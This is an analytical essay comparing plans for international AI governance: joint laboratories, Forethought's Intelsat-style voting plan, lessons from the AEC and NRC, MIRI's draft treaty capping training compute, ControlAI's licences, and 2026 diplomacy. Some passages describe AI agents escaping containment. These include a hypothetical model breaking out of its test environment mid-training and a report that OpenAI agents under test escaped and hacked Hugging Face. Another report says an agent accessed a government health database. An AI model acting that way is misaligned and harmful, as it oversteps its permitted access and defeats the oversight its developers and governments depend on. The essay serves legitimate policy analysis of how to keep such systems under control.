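The partnership would add a competitor to the race. Its supporters hope that a reputation for responsible work would attract researchers and push other developers to improve. But members would join largely to become less dependent on the leading powers, which would give them a reason not to slow down. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Blueprint, also leads both of the main international assessments of AI's risks. There is no evidence that this has affected the assessments, but if governments built the partnership, he should not assess its models.

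### Votes in proportion to investment

The third model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

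Votes depended on expected use. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American vote, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

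The first agreement was temporary. The permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat. The United States had accepted this in advance because it wanted a quick deal and expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make a similar commitment.

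Intelsat also had some power over its competitors. The first agreement ruled out regional satellite systems. Under the second, members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat, partly about whether the new system would cause it significant economic harm. Regional systems spread in the 1980s anyway. This probably benefited telephone customers, but a joint AI project that failed to restrain its competitors would not end the race.

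Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a concrete plan, which its author calls a work in progress. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the training.

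The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. All countries that comply with the rules would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be offered for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, which the other founders' combined 15% would be just enough to supply.

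However, companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone as well. The plan's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Negotiators for Germany or Japan would want to restore it.

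| | MAGIC | Blueprint | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, China and any other willing state | Mid-sized AI powers | Nine founders; others can buy shares |
| Votes | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | By shares; 52% for the United States |
| Funding | Member states | Members' money, computing power, data and staff | Sale of shares to states and companies |
| Security | Isolated site, vetted staff | Members' own data centres where possible | Weights split among the founders; off-switches |
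| Who decides on release | Apparently the laboratory | The founders | Two-thirds of votes, perhaps with six founders |
| Who gets access | All members, after safety checks | Members, probably by licence | Members; paying customers in compliant countries |
| Power over other developers | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP | None | Approves members' training above 10^27 FLOP |

Under Forethought's plan, the project would also decide which non-members were "in good standing", and the rest would lose all trade related to AI. A developer would therefore license its competitors and choose which countries to punish. Votes would be proportional to each voter's financial stake in the developer's success.

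### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954, a new law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and protecting the public from it. The commission devoted most of its attention and money to weapons and the promotion of reactors. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, its early regulators wanted to ensure safety without impeding the industry's growth.

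These aims soon came into conflict. In 1956, a group of companies applied to build the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the design was safe for that site. The commission was eager for private companies to start building, so it withheld the report from the public and approved construction. Congress responded the next year by making such reports public. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, without harming anyone outside the plant.

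By the early 1970s, some of the commission's experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in the larger reactors that companies were building. But the office that developed new reactors also controlled the budget for safety research, and it gave priority to its next design. The commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from that office in 1973.

By then, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to divide the commission. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency began work on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Capture was one reason for the change, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations also presented the bill as a way to manage the government's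 scattered energy programmes more efficiently (*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, 1974).

### Whether the division reduced capture

A law review article from the period, *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, asked whether the new regulator, the NRC, would guard the public interest. The record is mixed. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand earthquakes. The order was expensive for the reactors' owners, which suggests the NRC had some independence, although in its last months the AEC had also ordered some reactors to close for inspection.

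Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. This is not very surprising, since the NRC had inherited most of its staff from the AEC's regulatory side.

The problem outlasted that generation. In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered closing it by the end of the year, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the NRC's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay. By then the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still depended on the industry for information, and fees from plant owners funded most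 of its budget.

Comparing the years before and after 1975 would prove little, because power companies stopped ordering reactors in the same decade, mainly for economic reasons. The government's nuclear weapons plants may be a better comparison. The 1974 act left most of them outside the NRC's authority, and the Department of Energy continued to regulate its own plants. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, contamination was so serious that the FBI raided the plant in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Commercial reactors, which had an outside regulator, caused far less contamination.

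The weapons plants were also older and used dirtier processes, so this doesn't prove that outside regulation made the difference. But their secrecy, an important similarity to a joint AI laboratory, kept outsiders from seeing what was wrong. Overall, the evidence suggests that separating developer from regulator removes one cause of capture but leaves the others in place.

### The IAEA's double mandate

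The IAEA seems to be a counterexample to the idea that developer and regulator need to be separate, since it still both promotes nuclear energy and safeguards it. Its Board has found Iran in non-compliance even though the agency gives technical help to Iran's Bushehr power plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and technical assistance can support each other. Many countries have little interest in inspections but want help with cancer treatment, agriculture or power plants, so the assistance gives them a reason to take part. The agency can also withhold this help, as it did in 2007 when it suspended 22 of the 55 aid projects involving Iran.

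However, the IAEA does not own power reactors or sell their electricity, so it loses no investment if its inspectors find uranium missing. Its inspectors also look for diversion to weapons, which is separate from whether a reactor is a good product. The AEC, by contrast, had to judge the safety of the technology it was trying to establish. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for one body that inspects AI companies and helps poorer countries use AI, perhaps through something like Ho and colleagues' Collaborative, but a poor one for a body that trains its own frontier model and decides whether the model is safe.

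### The arguments for and against combining the roles

The best argument for a single project with authority over other developers is that it would end the race among its members. A company that pauses for safety today may lose customers to a competitor. If all the members' frontier training took place in one project, that project could pause without falling behind any of them. Forethought thinks even a few months of delay could be very valuable once AI systems can speed up AI research. But the benefit depends on who joins. If China stayed out, an American-led project might face as much pressure to hurry as American companies do now.

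Combining the roles would also give regulators direct access to technical expertise. The FAA lacked engineers and so relied on Boeing, and an AI regulator could have the same problem. In a joint project, the people deciding whether to stop a training run could work beside those carrying it out and see problems before anyone wrote a report. A single site is probably also easier to guard than five.

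But closeness did not help the AEC's safety advisers in 1956. They had enough expertise, but the commission overruled them because it wanted the reactor. The financial pressure on an AI project could be much greater. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The Blueprint's growth rate implies only about $38 billion in 2030, though part of the gap may come from counting different things. Even at the lower figure, a board of investors would find it hard to decide that the finished model was too dangerous to use.

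A monopoly would also leave few people able to contradict the laboratory. Under MAGIC, almost everyone with recent experience of frontier training would work there, under a duty of secrecy, and could not do similar work after leaving. An outside auditor would struggle to hire anyone who understood the models. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A network would help only if its laboratories could publish criticism of one another.

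The laboratory's power would also grow over time, because the threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall as training methods improved. Each reduction would stop more companies and universities from doing work that had been legal, and the body proposing it might benefit from their absence. *International AI Institutions* cites a broader criticism by Howard, who thinks centralised control would favour laboratories that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal their models.

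Governments can set up a joint project without giving it these powers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow only an international joint laboratory to develop very high-risk AI. A separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance, a council would make the main political decisions, and another body would settle disputes. This arrangement would still end the race, provided that the agency has authority over the laboratory as well as everyone else.

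The history of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that a regulator separate in more than name would need its own income, its own safety research and some staff from outside the laboratory. Governments could exempt the agency from any ban on former laboratory employees doing related work, so that it could hire them. They could also let it publish its objections after removing any technical secrets. Separation would still achieve little if the same few governments controlled both bodies. Giving countries with no shares in the project a majority on the agency's board would reduce that risk, but the largest investor would probably resist it.

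### The test case as the project's own run

The company in the test case is American, its data centre is in the Emirates and its customers are in Germany. Under MAGIC, the company could not train the model, because the run is a thousand times the threshold. Under Forethought's plan, the run is at the limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a slightly larger one would need the project's approval. The project might refuse and carry out the larger run itself, perhaps with the company as its contractor. Under the Blueprint, the company would go ahead with its run under national law, and the partnership might train a similar model of its own.

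| Who could refuse | MAGIC | Blueprint, for the partnership's run | Intelsat for AGI | Laboratory with a separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of training | The laboratory | The managers or member governments | The United States alone can approve it | The agency, if it has authority over the laboratory |
| Continued training after an accident | The laboratory; in practice, the host state | The managers or member governments | A majority of votes, or a founder with an off-switch | The agency |
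| Internal use | The laboratory | The founders | Unclear | The agency, if its rules cover internal use |
| Release | The laboratory | The founders | More than a third of votes | The agency |

The Emirates lose their say under the first and third designs, since the training moves to Singapore or to a founding country. Germany does better under Forethought's plan than under any arrangement described so far, because as a founder it has a vote on release and access to off-switches in the project's data centres. The plan also divides the encrypted weights among the founders so that no country can take the model for itself. This protects a stored model better than one in training, because the chips need working access to the weights during training.

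Suppose, as before, that the partly trained model breaks out of its test environment on day 20. Starting or continuing a run is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could outvote all the other members and continue the run. To stop it, Germany would have to use an off-switch, if the plan allows one founder to do so alone. That power would be useful in an emergency but would make the project easy to disrupt. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance each month of stopping the run by mistake or to win a concession, the chance of at least one stoppage in four months would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. Requiring three founders to act together would make the switch harder to abuse, but Germany would then need to persuade two others while the model was still running.

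## Treaty plans that limit training

A joint laboratory would still train frontier models. Governments that doubt anyone can do this safely could instead ban the largest training runs everywhere. *Taking control* combined a joint laboratory with a worldwide cap on training compute, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* put the cap into treaty language. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, makes the milder recommendation that developers be allowed to exceed a compute threshold under oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about AI smarter than people, published the most detailed draft in November 2025.

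### What the MIRI draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think such AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They want the delay to last until somebody does, possibly for decades. They are not experts in international law and offer the fifteen articles of their draft agreement as an illustration. In practice, they expect the work to be divided among several treaties.

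Like Belfield, they would limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

| Activity | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | 7 days |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring; only listed methods | 2 years |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | No limit to reach |
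| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | 73 days |
| Running an existing model | Allowed, but larger clusters need monitoring | No limit to reach |

The cap of 10^24 operations is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded the cap by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for error as training methods improve.

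The draft is inconsistent about medium-sized training runs. Article IV requires approval for them, while a note on the article mentions only reporting. Requiring approval would give the coalition's leaders a say in these runs in every member state.

To enforce the limits, members would have to find their chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, using cameras and power measurements, until monitoring features inside chips are ready. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were training a banned model, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

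The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, including work on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. Each government would punish banned research at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

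### Who votes, who inspects and who judges

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with power over AI development. It would appoint the director-general, set the budget and approve inspections of suspected sites, all by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would approve medium-sized training runs, coordinate monitoring and adjust the technical rules, but any Council member could veto its decisions.

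Other members would have a representative in the division that classifies research, could suggest amendments and would attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on the Council. An amendment would take effect for everyone once the Council agreed, so two governments could amend the treaty at one meeting. By comparison, ICAO needed nearly ten years to enlarge its council.

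The dispute procedure is also fast. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't settle the matter, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. The Council would then judge whether the state had breached the treaty. It could demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

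However, the consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under nuclear safeguards, the veto comes after a breach has been found, but in MIRI's design it comes before. Baruch wanted the great powers to give up their veto over nuclear violations, while Scher and colleagues accept a veto in order to get both powers to join.

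The treaty plans partly compensate for blocked inspections by letting the two powers check each other. Each would run its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If one side blocked an inspection, the other would still have information from these sources, but no official finding to show anyone else.

### States outside the coalition

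Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Companies in non-member countries could still rent monitored computing power in member states, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could end this access too. They present access to chips as the main reward for joining.

Any state, member or not, that appeared to be working towards superintelligence would first face measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "protective actions", such as cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the target state's government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

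The Council would review each attack, again apparently by consensus, so the United States or China could bomb a data centre without good reason and block any criticism from the Council. Smaller members would have the same right to attack but could not block criticism.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, rather than the NPT's three, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. This would stop a country from leaving with its equipment, as North Korea did, but only if the country complied. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

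### Why a coalition instead of a UN body

Scher and colleagues want each country's power over the treaty to match its power over AI. Only the United States and China would need to agree on the terms. Most frontier development happens there, so no agreement can work without them, and rules are easier to change when few countries decide them. But Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to restrain every country, because a pause by only one or two would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next would catch up in a couple of years.

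In the coalition, only the United States and China would have vetoes, whereas in the Security Council France, Russia and the United Kingdom would have them too.

The draft would still keep some connection to the UN. An appeal to the Security Council is one of the steps that should normally come before force. The coalition could also refer violations to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as can be done under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft bases protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

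That legal basis is doubtful. Article 51 mentions an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. Members of a treaty also cannot waive the rights of countries outside it. The Security Council could solve both problems by authorising force, so the coalition probably needs the Council more than the draft suggests, at least against a non-member with powerful allies.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. As in Iran, an attack on a data centre could destroy hardware but also end inspectors' access, so the coalition would know less about what remained.

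### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators and would permit some training that MIRI's draft bans. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *Taking control*, also worked on the earlier compute-cap treaty.

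| Licence | Who needs it | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers using more than 10^25 FLOP | Plans for managing risks and shutting the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Proof that changes to the model keep it within the rules |

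The second threshold equals the combined speed of about 100 of the chips in the test case. At that speed, a training run would take over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the compute licence should cover every site that could practically do a run large enough to need a training licence.

Regardless of how much computation they used, developers could not legally build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, that can escape its test environment or that improves other AI systems. They would also need a safety case for dangerous abilities. The regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its systems and seek prosecution.

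The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that commissioners from both parties lead the regulator. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund it, as they partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI argues that fees would align incentives and encourage prompt decisions. The record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also depended on fees, suggests that they don't prevent regulatory capture.

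*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's broader plan, places such national measures in a first phase meant to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. In the second phase, international bodies would handle rules, research and disputes, so that rivalry between states does not destroy the arrangement. The third phase would be for developing the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

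A separate body for disputes is an improvement on MIRI's Council, which both writes the rules and judges breaches. But if the research body, GUARD, helps make the rules, the conflict between developer and regulator returns. One reader compared the plan to an intelligence version of the Manhattan Project combined with a ban on competitors. The plan also needs regulators who are somewhat independent of politicians, which would be hard to guarantee in China's one-party state.

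### Different authorities for training and use

MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs and let the technical body decide on medium-sized ones. National law would determine whether a company may sell a permitted model. The technical body could test new models only to find out whether the limits need changing. It would also check that chips running older models were not being used for banned training, but it would not approve each use.

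Verification is the main reason for this division. Inspectors can tell more easily whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is helping with dangerous research. Training needs much faster connections between chips, for example. Anyone can download many older models, so a ban on running them would be very hard to enforce. Countries also lose less by joining if they can keep using today's AI.

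These plans assume that existing models are fairly safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that these models did not obviously speed up work on superintelligence, but warned that a later treaty would need more control over how models are used. At the growth rate in the UN Panel's report, AI agents could handle software tasks about 4 to 13 times as long by November 2026 as they could in August 2025. A treaty signed then would probably need inspectors to check what models were doing as well as whether chips were being used to train new ones.

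Under ControlAI's plan, the AI regulator makes both decisions, but at different times. It would assess risks before training and later examine applications, automatically approving those that didn't make the model more capable. In the American edition, a company would also declare which sectors it wanted to serve and get their regulators' approval, so a health authority might have to approve a medical use of a model that the AI regulator had already allowed. ControlAI wants to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. Dividing approval between regulators is sensible because an AI regulator can judge whether a model might escape control but may know little about prescribing drugs.

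### The founders' advantage

The technical body MIRI proposes may resist industry capture better than a joint laboratory would, because it would have no model to sell, no duty to promote AI and no companies on its board. Firms could still lobby the American and Chinese governments, and a veto from either would be enough to block a stricter rule.

A greater danger is that the founders could capture the system. They could approve training projects at home and refuse similar ones elsewhere, or keep chip-making equipment from members they distrusted, since such transfers need the Council's consensus. Even if they applied every rule fairly, the cap would preserve their lead. Companies in the United States and China could keep selling models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but nobody in Germany or India could legally train a comparable model. Other countries made a similar complaint about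 the NPT, in which the nuclear powers at least promised eventual disarmament.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement reflects the existing distribution of power, and they allow for a larger Council. But every new member would have a veto, so making the Council more representative would also make it slower. Giving other members a majority vote on breaches would protect them better, though neither founder would have much reason to accept it.

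Coordination looks easier under this plan than under most of the others. One technical body would keep the register of chips and issue one set of limits, so a company would not face three inspectorates with different definitions. The separate American and Chinese checks would duplicate some of the body's work, but neither government would be likely to trust the result without them.

### Political will, cheaper training and espionage

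Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty does not yet have the political support it needs. They expect this to change if leaders believe that superintelligence carries even a 10% risk of human extinction. Governments could begin with joint declarations, then set up secure channels, notify each other of large training runs, and test verification before accepting binding limits. The channel that the United States and China were setting up in late 2026 resembles one of these early steps, although neither country had agreed to any limits.

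Countries have accepted arms limits below what they already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up thousands of warheads. These are useful precedents for limiting AI training, but small chip clusters are harder to count than battleships, and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s.

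Finding the chips may also take longer than the treaty allows. Authorities would have until day 120 to register all the clusters. According to estimates in the draft's appendix, they could register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but would not reach those near the limit of 16 until the second year. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They suggest that governments could register large sites first and smaller ones later. This seems more realistic, but they warn that it would give states more time to hide chips.

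Better training methods create a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, it would be 81 times lower, so a model that now takes 16 H100s two years to train would take them about nine days. One reader of *A Narrow Path* likewise objected that watching large data centres does little to stop better algorithms.

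In reply, they propose restricting the research as well. If this cut the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the same 81-fold reduction would take about 17 years. The technical body could also lower the thresholds. But nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress, and an entirely different kind of AI might need few specialised chips.

A research ban also has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Governments might monitor where many of these people work and where they are. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and accept that governments could abuse them, but they argue that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of a few people. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely superintelligence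 is without a treaty.

Inspectors could also use the treaty to spy, so the draft includes several protections. Inspectors would log their access to training data, sensitive military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, and both the accuser and the accused would approve the team for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would be allowed to report only information relevant to the treaty.

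These protections are weaker than they look. The technical body has to give everything it receives to the United States and China, so any trade secret in its files would reach the two governments that could gain most from it. Members also promise not to interfere with one another's lawful "national technical means" of verification. In older arms control treaties, the term mostly meant satellites, but MIRI's definition includes cyber capabilities. A government that found a foreign agency inside a data centre's network might struggle to tell whether the agency was checking for banned training or stealing a model.

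The register would be sensitive too. Scher and colleagues point out that chips gathered in known places are easier to destroy in a crisis, which they count as a deterrent. But for a country without a Council seat, the register would give potential attackers a list of targets. The draft could reduce these risks by letting the technical body withhold information unrelated to compliance, but each founder would then have to trust the body to judge what was unrelated.

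### The test case above the cap

The American company's planned run in the Emirates would use a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows and a hundred times as much as ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. The table applies each plan as if all three countries had joined it.

| Question | MIRI's draft | ControlAI's licences |
|---|---|---|
| May B have the chips? | Yes, in a monitored facility | Yes, if B's regulator licenses the data centre |
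| May the training start? | No | Only with a training licence |
| Who inspects? | The coalition's inspectors; the United States and China also check | National regulators |
| May the company release the model? | There is no new model; older ones stay in use | The regulator decides on applications, perhaps with sector regulators |
| Who can order a stop? | The Council, by consensus; any member may use force as a last resort | The regulator's board |
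| Who hears appeals? | The Council, for states only | Presumably national courts |

MIRI's draft deals with internal use better than the earlier plans because the company never gets a new model to use. The data centre could keep running older models, and German customers could keep buying access to them.

Suppose the Emirates turn the inspectors away and the company starts training the same day. China complains at once, the Emirates use their five days to reply, and the Council approves an inspection that should take place by day 6. Although this procedure is far quicker than the IAEA's, the data centre would pass the cap in less than three hours, and by day 6 the run would have used about 50 times the permitted computation. If the Emirates still refused, sanctions might take longer to work than the remaining 110 days of training, leaving a cyberattack or a military strike as the remaining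 options.

The case is much worse if the United States supports its company. The United States could block the inspection and the finding, and China would have to accept the training run or attack a site in a country friendly to Washington. Germany would have no vote in either case.

Under ControlAI's plan, the company might get permission to train the model. The Emirati regulator would license the data centre, but it is unclear whether the training licence would come from the Emirates, the United States or both. If the partly trained model broke out of its test environment on day 20, this would violate one of the general prohibitions, and a regulator could stop the run and delete the model. The company could not use the finished model to improve other AI systems, even privately. If the American and Emirati regulators disagreed about any of this, only the second phase of *A Narrow Path* would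 provide an international body to settle it.

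## The 2026 dispute over a new international agency

Researchers and campaigners wrote most of the plans for an international AI agency. In September 2026, a group of presidents and prime ministers asked UN members to consider creating a similar body. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late November, governments had backed several competing texts, which differed on whether to create a new institution, where to put it and what it should be able to do.

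### What Finland and Norway asked for

Finland and Norway led the group, and on 21 September the Finnish president's office published the group's text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a tested ability that triggers a rule.

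The wording is cautious, since exploring an idea commits nobody to it. An institution that "enables" verification could send out inspectors like the IAEA's, or it could just publish test methods for others to use. It could call a meeting of states, but nothing in the text would let it stop a training run. The leaders also leave open whether the institution would be part of the UN, since their description fits both a specialised agency like ICAO and a treaty body with no link to the UN. This vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it leaves unsettled the questions on which plans for an agency usually differ.

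Leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Eleven of the states are in Europe, two are in Africa (Kenya and South Africa) and none is in Latin America. The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among the signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. By November there were 32, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

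These countries have some influence even without the two leading AI powers. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act across the EU's market. Kazakhstan's president also signed, although his country had already signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so governments evidently don't treat signing one of these texts as rejecting the others.

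The call's most original idea is to bring states together when AI reaches a capability threshold. Unlike a limit on computation, such a threshold would not become outdated as training methods improved. But somebody has to test for the capability, and the call's only mandatory tests come before deployment. A company that waited until then to test would discover a dangerous capability after training had ended, when its staff might already be using the model.

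The leaders also do not say what should happen to a model while states are meeting to discuss it. If the model in the test run crosses a threshold on day 60 and the states meet 14 days later, the run will be 64% complete when they meet, unless a rule pauses it. A pause would leave 100,000 chips idle for two weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost 100,000 × 2 × 24 × 14, or about $67 million, about 12% of the cost of the whole run. This cost would not ruin a company, but it would give the company a strong reason to dispute the test result.

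Stock exchanges provide a precedent for such an automatic pause. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that exchanges halt trading at a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An AI institution could work the same way if its members agreed on the threshold and the length of the pause before any particular company was affected.

### The Security Council meeting

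On 23 September, two days after the call, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes potentially harmful cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make it a matter for the Council. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

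Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke to the Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new threats. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models.

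Amodei's example would be easy to agree on partly because it adds so little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans its parties from developing such weapons by any method. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it set requirements for AI companies, such as tests a model must pass before anyone outside the company can use it.

The American and Chinese governments took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wanted restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian site CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. China had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch either, so its general support for cooperation is weak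 evidence that it would accept this particular institution.

### The Paris declaration

President Macron brought governments and AI companies together online on 9 November. The meeting produced a joint declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and warn one another about serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

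Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Few other texts mention internal use. But the developers operate these mechanisms, and nobody else gets the right to order a shutdown. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they would presumably judge that themselves.

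The declaration's text and list of signatories changed while it was open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society representatives, including Bengio. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The French and Dutch versions add "verification" to the Canadian version's priorities but do not specify who would do it. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

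The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency had announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

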